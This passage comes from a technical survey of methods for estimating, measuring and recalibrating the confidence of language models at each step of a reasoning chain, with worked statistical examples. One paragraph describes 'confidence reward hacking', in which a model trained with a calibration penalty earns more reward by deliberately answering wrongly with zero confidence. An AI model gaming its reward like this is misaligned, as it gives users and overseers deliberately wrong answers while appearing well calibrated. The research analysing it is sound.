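That condition often fails when a model reasons step by step, because it can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it. On mathematics, base models that reasoned in steps were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the replies was much lower than its accuracy. Post-training also caused miscalibration, usually overconfidence. In one family of Mistral models, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. A vote share from a modern assistant that reasons before it answers therefore needs testing before anyone treats it as a probability.

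#### Resampling a single step

One can estimate a model's confidence in step 6 by keeping the first five steps fixed and having the model write the sixth again several times. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) sampled ten continuations of up to 200 tokens for each step they tested, and used the share consistent with the original step as the model's confidence in it. To limit computation, they tested at most 20 steps per solution, which could still require up to 200 continuations and 40,000 tokens.

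This measures whether the model would make the same move again, and a model with a firm misconception would repeat its mistake every time. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 63 percent of competition mathematics problems right but only 6 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Its average step agreement fell only from 0.73 to 0.65. Agreement doesn't have to fall as far as accuracy, because one bad step among many good ones can ruin a solution, but the small drop gave little indication of how much harder the second set was.

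Gani and colleagues also compared resampling with two other sources of confidence on the same solutions. For the model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, the average confidence was 0.82 from the model's internal states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampling. Multiplying ten steps at those values would give 0.14, 0.007 and 0.03, respectively. They calculated the token-based figure by dividing an average of log-probabilities by eight and capping the result at 1, so it lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability.

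#### Agreement with correct solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues developed a method for scoring each step when a model reveals only its text (*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, 2026). They sample 20 solutions to a problem and keep those whose final answer is correct. A step scores high if similar steps appear in the correct solutions. One version compares the text of the steps. Another represents each solution as a network of intermediate results and trains a small model to recognize the parts that correct solutions share.

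Their "confidence" is a reliability score, not the probability of generating the step. The score works fairly well for finding errors. The network version had the best AUROC in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, with values between 0.58 and 0.81. When they showed models the step scores and told them an answer was wrong, the models corrected up to 13.5 percent more of their wrong answers than when told only that the answer was wrong.

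The scores are much weaker as probabilities. The expected calibration error of the network version runs from 0.18 to 0.41, although Liu and colleagues describe the scores as well calibrated. A score of 0.95 indicates little more than that a step resembles steps in correct solutions. A correct step in an unusual solution can score low because, like a wrong step, it lacks that resemblance.

The method also requires knowing which sampled answers are correct, at least when building its reference solutions. When the correct answers are unknown, one can treat the most common answer as correct. This made almost no difference for Phi-4, where the solutions chosen this way overlapped with the correct ones by about 80 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B the overlap was about 28 percent, and the AUROC on a question-answering dataset fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

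### Confidence for individual pieces of evidence

Chains of factual claims are easier to divide into steps than free-form reasoning. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions that combine two or three facts and write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. In one example, the question is whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The model correctly answers Kurosawa but dates his first award to 1980 instead of 1951. Its confidence is 0.8 for the answer and 0.3 for the triplet with the wrong year, so the triplet's score points to a mistake that the answer's score doesn't reveal.

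On 1,000 Japanese questions, they compared three sources of confidence for the triplets with a single stated number for the whole chain. The table gives the expected calibration errors:

| | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.095 | Not available | Not available |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| Stated number per triplet | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
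| Stated number for the chain | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.516 |

The first row has gaps because the hosting service did not reveal token probabilities for those models. Sampling was more consistent across models, while token probabilities did best on GPT-4.1-mini but worse than sampling on the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The last two rows show that dividing the chain into triplets didn't by itself improve the calibration of stated confidences. A simple rescaling fitted on graded examples helped, cutting the error for GPT-4.1-mini's triplets from 0.297 to 0.125. Dividing the chain into triplets also helped find correct answers that rested on false evidence, with an AUROC of up to 0.84.

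Token probabilities and sampled confidences are different kinds of probability, even when the numbers are the same. The token probabilities of the second triplet are conditional on the first, which the model has already written. The sampled confidence is marginal, because it is the share of all ten samples that contain the triplet, whatever else they contain. Anyone who plans to combine the numbers needs to know which kind they have.

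### Graders trained to score steps

The main kind of separate grader is the process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. Running one takes little compute compared with repeated sampling and doesn't require access to the model that wrote the steps. Most of the effort goes into labeling the training data.

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Generation Process*, trained models to predict, partway through an answer, whether the final answer would be right. They made their labels by completing cut-off answers many times, as Math-Shepherd did for its soft labels. With ten completions at every branch and three successive cuts, the full tree would take 11,110 generations per question. They instead grouped similar fragments and continued only from representative ones, which takes k(1 + mT) generations for k completions, m groups and T cuts, or 100 in this example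 with three groups.

On GSM8K, the trained Llama 2 model had an expected calibration error of 0.067, averaged over the course of an answer, compared with about 0.20 for two existing step-by-step methods. For the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the error was 0.107, and the same two methods again had errors of about 0.20.

Most graders are meant mainly to pick the best of several solutions. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that this requires only ranking them correctly, so a grader can do it well and still be badly calibrated. It also finds that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of eventual success. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore measures overestimation separately, with a squared error that counts only the cases where the grader's score exceeds the success rate of repeated completions. A grader tuned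 to a strong solver's success rate may also be too optimistic about a weak solver.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution, and an unjustified "99 percent" costs nothing. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for misplaced confidence:

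reward = Y − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

This is highest when c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly, whatever answer it gives. Because p² rises with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

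The second property is easy to lose. With the penalty alone, an honest model with even odds on its best answer earns −0.25 on average. It could get 0 by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens on practical datasets. Keeping the reward for correctness doesn't always prevent it. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with a 25 percent chance of being right earns 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125 on average, so a deliberate error again earns more. Tan and colleagues show that the penalty is safe only at a weight of 1 or less, and that safe rewards can push a model toward overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on which mistake is penalized more.

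A logarithmic penalty creates the same incentive, because it has no upper limit. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) scores the model's confidence with a logarithmic reward after the model has given its answer, so the model can't gain by changing the answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a squared penalty in ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the expected calibration error was 0.37 after standard training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0 and 62.1 percent). On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six unfamiliar datasets, the model trained on document questions had an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after standard training and 0.40 for the base model.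 An error of 0.21 is still too large to assume that answers given a confidence of 0.95 are right 95 percent of the time.

Fine-tuning for stated confidence may also improve other sources of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it reduced error from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar data for a confidence that combined stated numbers across repeated samples.

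These results concern confidence in a whole answer, but the owner needs a confidence for each of ten steps. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that most methods ask for the confidence after the answer, though one asks before it. *RL-ARC* (2026), however, uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as confidence in the answer, and Tan and colleagues describe a method that attaches a confidence to every sentence and rewards it according to whether the sentence is factually correct. A model trained only on final answers may be well calibrated on those answers and still give poor confidence estimates for its steps.

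### Choosing a source

If the owner has a small budget and uses a commercial model that returns only text, she can ask it to state a number at each step. She should specify the event, for example "the probability that this step is true, assuming the earlier steps are right", and use graded examples to correct the usual overconfidence. With a larger budget, she can sample repeatedly, which works best for short factual claims because it is easy to tell when two of them mean the same thing.

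With an open model, the average token probability over the full text is a sensible first signal and takes almost no extra computation. Adding a true-or-false question at the end gives a second signal for little more. Both need correcting on graded examples from the same model and of similar difficulty. For someone who can also retrain the model and has many questions with known answers, training with a reward for calibrated confidence is worth the effort.

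A grader is useful for deciding during a long run whether to let the run continue, because the grader's score is usually a forecast of the final result. Agreement with correct solutions is a good way to find the step that most deserves a second look. Its scores are poor probabilities, but this task requires only their order.

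## Measuring calibration on real answers

To test whichever source she chooses, the owner needs a batch of confidences from cases like her own and a grade for each answer or step. She also needs to know how much the result could change with a different batch.

### Sampling and grading

The sample should come from the intended use, with the same kind of question, prompt and model. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, shows why the model matters. Agents are models that act over many steps, for example by editing code. Cao studied a predictor that reads the start of an agent's run and forecasts whether the run will succeed. Using 4,989 runs by ten models on the same 500 programming tasks, Cao tested the predictor on each model after training it on the other nine.

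Most of the unseen models had similar calibration errors. For forecasts of success, the median difference between two models was only 0.018. But for GPT-5 mini, the forecasts exceeded the observed success rate by a median of 0.138, even after correcting for the model's overall success rate. An average over all ten models would not have shown this gap.

The grades must refer to the same event as the confidence. Grades for whether each step is true can't be used to test a forecast that the solution will reach a correct answer. Wrong grades also distort the measurement. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of the answers it gives at 0.95, but one reference answer in ten is wrong. Correct answers to those questions are marked as errors, so only about 86 percent appear to be right and the model looks overconfident.

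The owner also has to decide how many steps to grade. To measure an accuracy near 0.95 to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence, she needs about 460 independent steps. That margin is wide for her purpose, because ten steps at 0.93 multiply to 0.48 and ten at 0.97 multiply to 0.74. Steps from the same chain also tend to be right or wrong together. If any two steps in a chain have a correlation of 0.2, then 460 steps from 46 chains carry about as much information as 164 independent ones.

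### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose she grades 100 answers from a model that uses only three confidence values:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

To estimate the ECE from a sample, an analyst sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. The gap in each bin is the difference between average confidence and the share right, without its sign. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

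ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The signed gap is the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, here 0.76 − 0.73 = +0.03. A positive value means overconfidence.

Some analysts also report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin (0.10 in this example). It can be much larger than the average gap. When Ma and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the full text of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to GSM8K, the ECE was 0.053 but the worst bin was off by 0.481.

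### How bins and small samples distort ECE

The example had three obvious bins, but token probabilities can be different for every answer, so the analyst has to decide where each bin begins and ends. If she puts all 100 answers in a single bin, the errors partly cancel and the ECE is 0.03. If the confidences differ slightly (0.901, 0.902 and so on) and every answer gets its own bin, the ECE is about 0.36. Ten bins are common, with either equal widths or equal numbers of answers. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which of several methods appears best calibrated.

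Small samples push the ECE upward. Even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely get exactly 45 of 50, 21 of 30 and 10 of 20 answers right, and a deviation in either direction adds to the ECE. With bins of these sizes, such a model would have an average ECE of about 0.054. It would score 0.07 or more about 30 percent of the time, so the 0.07 in the example is weak evidence of miscalibration. With ten times as many answers, its average ECE would be only about 0.017, and a measured 0.07 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

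The 0.9 bin looks more suspicious on its own. If each of those answers had a 90 percent chance of being right, the model would get 40 or fewer of the 50 right only about one time in 40. But the owner picked out this bin after seeing the results for all three, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each confidence and its outcome:

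Brier score = average of (c − Y)².

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The three groups in the example contribute 8.5, 6.3 and 5.0, so the score is 19.8/100 = 0.198. A lower score is better. The Brier score is truthful in the sense described earlier, so statisticians call it a proper scoring rule.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts:

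Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate variance.

| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Squared gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.10² | 0.0070 |
| Resolution | Squared distance of each bin's accuracy from the overall 0.73 | 0.5 × 0.07² + 0.3 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.13² | 0.0061 |
| Base-rate variance | Variation in the outcomes themselves | 0.73 × 0.27 | 0.1971 |

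A high reliability value is bad, despite the name. High resolution is good because it means the confidences separate easier cases from harder ones. The parts combine to 0.0070 − 0.0061 + 0.1971 = 0.1980. The split is exact here because all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

A forecaster who gave every answer a confidence of 0.73 would have zero reliability error and zero resolution. Her Brier score would be 0.1971, slightly better than the model's. Taken at face value, the model's three confidence values are therefore slightly less useful than its overall accuracy. They contain information, but miscalibration raises the Brier score by more than that information lowers it.

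Brier scores are hard to compare across question sets because one component, the base-rate variance, depends on the share of answers that are right. A model with 99 percent accuracy can score 0.0099 by giving 99 percent confidence every time.

### What AUROC adds

AUROC measures discrimination directly. The example has 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones, which make 1,971 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 848 pairs and the same confidence in 685. Counting ties as half gives

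AUROC = (848 + 0.5 × 685) / 1,971 = 0.60.

With only 27 wrong answers, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.72. It includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so the sample is too small to show that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

In practice, discrimination helps the owner decide which answers to accept. If she accepts only those at 0.9, she keeps 50 answers, of which 80 percent are right. If she also accepts those at 0.7, she keeps 80 answers, of which 76 percent are right. If she accepts every answer, 73 percent are right, so she would have to discard half the answers to gain seven percentage points.

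A model that makes few mistakes can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got 95.8 percent of GSM8K problems right, and the ECE based on its answer tokens was 0.042, even though nearly every answer seems to have had a confidence close to 1.

Stated confidence often has the same weakness in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Most pairs of answers then have the same stated confidence, which keeps the AUROC close to 0.5. The paper also reports that the spread of a model's token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does.

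### Recalibration

If a model is consistently overconfident, graded examples can show how far to lower its numbers. Temperature scaling makes this correction with a single constant, T. It converts the confidence to log-odds, divides by T and converts back:

z = ln(c / (1 − c))

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A T above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5. In the worked example, T = 1.585 lowers 0.9 to the correct 0.80. But it also lowers 0.7, which was already correct, to 0.63, and it can't change 0.5. The ECE falls only from 0.07 to 0.04. Platt scaling adds a second constant, replacing z/T with az + b, so it can also shift all the confidences up or down.

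Isotonic regression finds the corrected values that best fit the grades without assuming a formula. It requires that a higher original confidence never gets a lower corrected one. In the example, it replaces 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. If accuracy in one bin were lower than in the bin below it, the method would merge the two.

The ECE on the 100 answers is now zero, but only because the correction used their grades. The owner needs a second set of graded answers to find out how well the correction works. Ma and colleagues did this in the test of Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard described earlier, where isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.064 and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.091.

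Recalibration does not improve discrimination. In the worked example, isotonic regression lowers the Brier score to 0.191 by removing the reliability error, but the resolution stays at 0.0061 and the AUROC at 0.60. The correction lowers the confidence of all 50 answers at 0.9 because it cannot separate the ten wrong answers from the rest. Isotonic regression changes the order of the answers only if it merges bins, and Platt scaling changes it only if the constant a is negative, which reverses the order. One of the 15 Platt fits by Ma and colleagues had a negative a.

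They also found that recalibration needs fewer examples on hard questions. If a model gets 95 percent of questions right, a random sample of 50 contains only two or three errors, too few to estimate how far to lower its confidence. A correction fitted to one model may also fail on another. When they fitted isotonic regression to Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset, Llama's ECE rose by 0.458.

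### Testing forecasts made during a chain

Some models estimate the chance of final success again after each step. To test such forecasts, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. A checkpoint is a point in the run, such as the end of a step, where the evaluator records the current forecast. She pairs each forecast with the final outcome of that run, then sorts the pairs from all runs and checkpoints into bins:

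TC-ECE = Σ over bins of (pairs in the bin / all pairs) × |share of successes − average forecast|.

The choice of checkpoints must not depend on the forecasts. If a system normally ends a run when its forecast is low, the evaluator should turn this feature off during the test. Otherwise, only runs with favorable forecasts reach the later checkpoints.

TC-ECE can miss errors because it pools all checkpoints. It is zero in the earlier example with 100 runs because the errors at the first and eighth checkpoints cancel out. The result also depends on how heavily long runs are weighted. If each run has the same total weight, the error rises to 0.10.

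The signed gaps at the two checkpoints, −0.10 and +0.20, show both errors and their directions. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting them alongside the average and the largest ECE across step positions, with the number of runs at each position. A signed gap compares only two averages, so it needs fewer runs than a binned ECE. This is useful late in a chain, where few runs remain.

The largest ECE is especially prone to the small-sample bias described above, so Lin and colleagues simulate a perfectly calibrated forecaster on the same pattern of runs and checkpoints. For a set of 300 runs with 954 checkpoints, the simulated forecaster's largest ECE was typically 2.2 times its pooled TC-ECE. A real forecaster with the same ratio may therefore not be especially miscalibrated at any one step.

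A single recalibration curve for all steps can also leave errors uncorrected. In one of their agent experiments, such a curve cut the TC-ECE to 0.028 but barely reduced overconfidence at late steps.

#### Resampling whole runs

All the checkpoints in a run share one outcome, so they are not independent tests. To measure the uncertainty in the error, the evaluator should resample whole runs. From 300 runs, she draws 300 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error. She does this 2,000 times and uses the middle 95 percent of the results as the uncertainty range.

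If the method includes recalibration, an analyst should refit the correction in each resample. When Lin and colleagues didn't, the intervals for two recalibrated or fitted forecasts were about half as wide as with refitting. When several agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks are a source of shared errors, so Cao resampled tasks together with all their runs.

#### A baseline that knows only the step number

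Long runs often fail more than short ones, so a forecast of success can look informative just because it falls as the run gets longer. Multiplying step confidences produces such a forecast even if the model gives every step the same 0.95.

Lin and colleagues therefore compare each forecast with a baseline that uses only the step number. The simplest version forecasts the past success rate of runs that reached the same step. In the 100-run example, it would forecast the actual success rates, 0.60 at the first checkpoint and 0.30 at the eighth. Both forecasts are calibrated, although the baseline has no information about what happened in any run. A model's own forecasts are worth producing only if they do better than this baseline.

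The baseline must not use the total length of the run, which nobody knows until the run ends. In one of the experiments by Lin and colleagues, 77 percent of runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13 percent of those that reached the six-step limit. A baseline that used the total length would therefore contain much of the information about the outcome in advance.

### Scoring early steps against the final answer

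Grading individual steps takes a lot of work, so researchers sometimes use the final answer as a substitute. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve 300 GSM8K problems, converted the average log-probability of each step's tokens into a confidence, and compared that confidence with whether the final answer was right. The ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

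This does not mean the model judged its later steps less accurately. If it gave every first step a confidence of 0.95 and 95 percent of those steps were right, its first-step confidence would have an ECE of zero. But only 63 percent of the final answers in this sample were right, so scoring the same confidences against them would give an ECE of 0.32. Zhao acknowledges the mismatch and interprets the results as calibration for eventual success, because the study had no grades for individual steps.

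Even with that interpretation, the numbers depend heavily on the confidence formula, which adds 1.5 to the average log-probability before converting it to a number between 0 and 1. A log-probability can't be above zero, so the confidence can't exceed 0.818. At the first step, all 300 confidences were between 0.802 and 0.818, and the ECE of 0.186 is roughly the difference between those values and the 63 percent accuracy. Without the added 1.5, the confidences were between 0.475 and 0.500 and the ECE was 0.133, but the problems were ranked in the same order.

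ECE probably increased across steps because average confidence stayed nearly constant, as Zhao notes, while accuracy varied. Only longer chains reach the eighth step, and longer chains in this sample were somewhat less likely to end in a right answer. A baseline that used only the step number could account for this. The trend itself is also uncertain. Grouping the steps into bins with equal numbers of answers gave a similar rise, from 0.195 to 0.357, but the rank correlation between step number and ECE was only 0.27, compared with 1 for a steady increase.

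### Published figures for current models

The calibration figures that cover the most models come from Humanity's Last Exam. Under its standard prompt, a model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference. The published metric, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count more than in ECE. The 100 answers in the worked example have an RMS error of √0.007, or 8.4 percent, compared with an ECE of 7 percent.

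On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which includes models from 2026, the most accurate model gets 54.8 percent of the questions right and has an RMS calibration error of 39 percent. The next two have almost the same accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 percent, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 percent. Among models with less than 10 percent accuracy, the errors range from 69 to 89 percent. More accurate models tend to be better calibrated, but accuracy is a poor guide to the calibration of any particular model.

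Part of the measured error comes from the exam itself. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions and could confirm only 668 without changes. They corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They then tested models available in early 2026 on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections:

| Model | Accuracy before | RMS error before | Accuracy after | RMS error after |
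|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40% | 46.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45% | 43.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55% | 38.8% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 56% | 36.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56% | 48.2% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66% | 38.2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 73% | 29.0% | 63% |

The errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. On only the questions whose text or reference answer had changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 percent. Many of what seemed to be its confident mistakes had been marked wrong because of flaws in the exam. But all seven models still had large errors after the corrections.

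Most of the error is general overconfidence. In figures that Scale published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 55 percent, an accuracy of 20.3 percent and an RMS error of 34 percent. For the older o1, average confidence was 93 percent, accuracy was 8.0 percent and the error was 83 percent. In both cases, the error is close to the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Recalibration could remove much of this error, but the published figures don't include AUROC, so they don't show how useful the corrected confidences would be.

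These figures are also weak evidence of how well calibrated models are on ordinary questions. When building the exam, Scale Labs and its partner accepted a question with an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it had failed them. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which weren't used to select the questions, but the questions are still unusually hard.

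ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but still scored worse than the benchmark's calibrated-random baseline.

Developers' own reports may use measures that don't involve stated confidence. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports how often the models decline to answer factual questions when they have no access to outside sources. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. These results help readers judge when the model will attempt an answer, but they can't show how often it is right when it states a confidence of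 0.95.

All these results concern whole answers. To test the ten numbers she plans to multiply, the owner has to grade steps from chains like her own and calculate the signed gap separately for steps with no earlier mistake.

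## When multiplying step confidences is valid

Multiplying the confidences in a ten-step chain, each 0.95, gives about 0.60. Whether this product is meaningful depends on which probabilities the ten values represent.

### The chain rule for reliability

Let R be the chain reliability for T steps, and let R_t be the probability that the first t steps are all right. The conditional step probability q_t is the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps were right. By the definition of conditional probability,

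q_t = R_t / R_{t−1}, with R_0 = 1.

Multiplying these ratios gives

q_1 × q_2 × … × q_T = (R_1 / 1) × (R_2 / R_1) × … × (R_T / R_{T−1}) = R_T = R.

Each numerator except the last cancels with the next denominator. This is the chain rule, and it holds exactly however the steps depend on each other. In the 400 graded chains from the first section, step 1 was right in 380 and both steps were right in 372, so the rule gives 380/400 × 372/380 = 372/400 = 0.93, the joint probability in the table.

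Independence is needed only if the marginal probabilities p_t replace the conditional probabilities. For ten steps at 0.95, the marginal product is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) assumes independence and uses the owner's numbers to put the success rate of a ten-step task at about 60 percent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat the same formula only as a baseline. With steps at 0.99, the baseline falls below one half at step 69, but they point out that dependence can push the true success rate well above or below it.

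*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* also adds a verifier that checks each step. The verifier catches a share c of the errors and repairs a share r of those. It also raises a false alarm on a share f of the correct steps and breaks a share b of those. The success rate per step becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Suppose the verifier catches 80 percent of errors and repairs 75 percent of those it catches, while it flags 10 percent of correct steps and breaks 10 percent of the ones it flags. Then p′ is 0.97 and the ten-step product rises to 0.74. If it instead flags 30 percent of correct steps and breaks 20 percent of those, the product falls to 0.45, which is lower than with no verifier. Both products assume that steps are independent if p′ is an average over all steps, but they are exact without that assumption if p′ is the success rate of a step when all earlier steps are correct.

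The marginal product is correct if q_t = p_t for every step after the first, even if the steps are not fully independent. For example, suppose two separate fair coins determine whether steps 1 and 2 are right. Step 3 is certain to be right if only step 1 is right, certain to be wrong if only step 2 is right, and otherwise has an even chance. Step 3 depends on step 1, since it is right 75 percent of the time when step 1 is right but 50 percent of the time overall. Its probability after two correct steps is also 50 percent, so the marginal product of 1/8 is correct.

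#### Testing a conditional confidence

A conditional confidence needs a different test from a marginal one. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls predictions calibrated on a set of cases when they add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose the predictions for "A and B" and for "B" are both calibrated. Höltgen shows that a constant prediction of A given B is then calibrated on the cases where B occurs if and only if the prediction equals P(A and B) / P(B).

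In the 400 chains, the right confidence for step 2 after a correct step 1 is therefore 0.93/0.95, or 0.979. Over the 380 chains with a correct first step, this gives 372 expected correct second steps, which matches the actual number. A grader who applied 0.979 to all 400 chains would expect about 392 correct second steps, find 380 and conclude that the model was overconfident. The marginal confidence of 0.95 matches the results over all 400 chains, but it looks underconfident on the 380 chains with a correct first step, where it gives only 361 expected correct second steps.

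### The same marginals in different chains

Suppose 1,000 chains have ten steps each, and each step is wrong in 50 of them. The chains then contain 500 errors in total, but the marginal probabilities do not determine how those errors are spread:

| How the errors fall | Chains with an error | Chains with every step right | Conditional probability at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same 50 chains | 50 | 950 | 1.00 |
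| Independently | 401 | 599 | 0.95 |
| Never two in one chain | 500 | 500 | 0.91 |

Chain reliability can't be below 0.50, because 500 errors can spoil at most 500 chains. It can't be above 0.95, because step 1 alone spoils 50. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, chain reliability lies between one minus the sum of the steps' doubts (the sum-of-doubts bound) and the reliability of the weakest step.

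The product of the marginal probabilities, 0.599, can therefore be 0.10 too high or 0.35 too low. Without information about how errors cluster, it is neither a reliable estimate nor a lower bound.

Calibration does not fix this. A model that gives every step 0.95 is perfectly calibrated at each step in all three rows of the table. Lin and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1, using the fair coin from the first section. A constant confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step whether the two steps succeed on the same side of the coin or on opposite sides, and the product is 0.25 in both cases. But chain reliability is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

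For two steps, they give a formula for the effect of dependence:

P(both right) = p_1 p_2 + ρ × √(p_1(1 − p_1)) × √(p_2(1 − p_2)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the 400 chains, both marginals are 0.95, so the formula becomes 0.93 = 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ, and ρ is about 0.58.

The correlation between two steps at 0.95 can be as high as 1 but no lower than about −0.05, because errors this rare hardly coincide even when they are independent. For a pair of steps, the marginal product can therefore be too high by at most 0.0025. These amounts add up over ten steps. In the last row of the table, every pair has a correlation of −0.05, and the marginal product is too high by 0.10. A grader who looked at pairs of steps might dismiss such a weak correlation as noise.

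With more than two steps, pairwise correlations also don't determine the chain's reliability. In the first section's example with two matching coins, every pair has zero correlation, but the product of the marginal probabilities is still wrong.

### Counting a step as right only while success is possible

These examples use local labels. A survival label marks a step "right" only if the run can still succeed, which changes the coin example where the two steps succeed on opposite sides. If the coin lands heads, step 1 achieves its goal but step 2 is then certain to fail, so step 1 is labeled "wrong". If the coin lands tails, step 1 itself fails. Because step 1 is never labeled "right", a constant confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. The calibrated confidence is 0, which gives the correct product.

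The survival label removes the overestimate but not the underestimate, contrary to Lin and colleagues, who conclude that the counterexample depends on the local label and that the survival label removes the problem. In the version where both steps succeed on heads, both survival labels are right half the time. The constant 0.5 is therefore still calibrated, but the product is 0.25 when the truth is 0.5.

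A run that has lost its chance of success never gets it back, so the last step is right under the survival label only if all the earlier ones were. The marginal probability of the last step is therefore already the chain reliability, and multiplying it by the others can only lower the result. Suppose each of ten steps has a 5 percent chance of ruining a run that can still succeed. The marginal survival probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and so on down to 0.60, and the last of these is the chain reliability. Their product is 0.06, which is a valid lower bound but far too low to be useful.

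### How far off the marginal product can be

Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues gives the exact difference between chain reliability and the marginal product. It comes from starting with the marginal product and replacing one marginal probability at a time with the conditional one. For three steps,

R − p_1 p_2 p_3 = q_1 (q_2 − p_2) p_3 + q_1 q_2 (q_3 − p_3).

In general, the difference is the sum over steps k = 2 to T of

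(q_1 × … × q_{k−1}) × (q_k − p_k) × (p_{k+1} × … × p_T).

The factors in the outer brackets are between 0 and 1, so dropping them gives a simple bound:

|R − p_1 × … × p_T| ≤ |q_2 − p_2| + … + |q_T − p_T|.

For the 400 two-step chains, the bound is 0.029 and the actual difference is 0.0275. For the ten-step chains whose errors all coincide, the bound is 0.45 and the difference is 0.35. For those whose errors never coincide, the bound is 0.17 and the difference is 0.10.

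Each term depends on the correlation ρ_k between step k being right and all the earlier steps being right:

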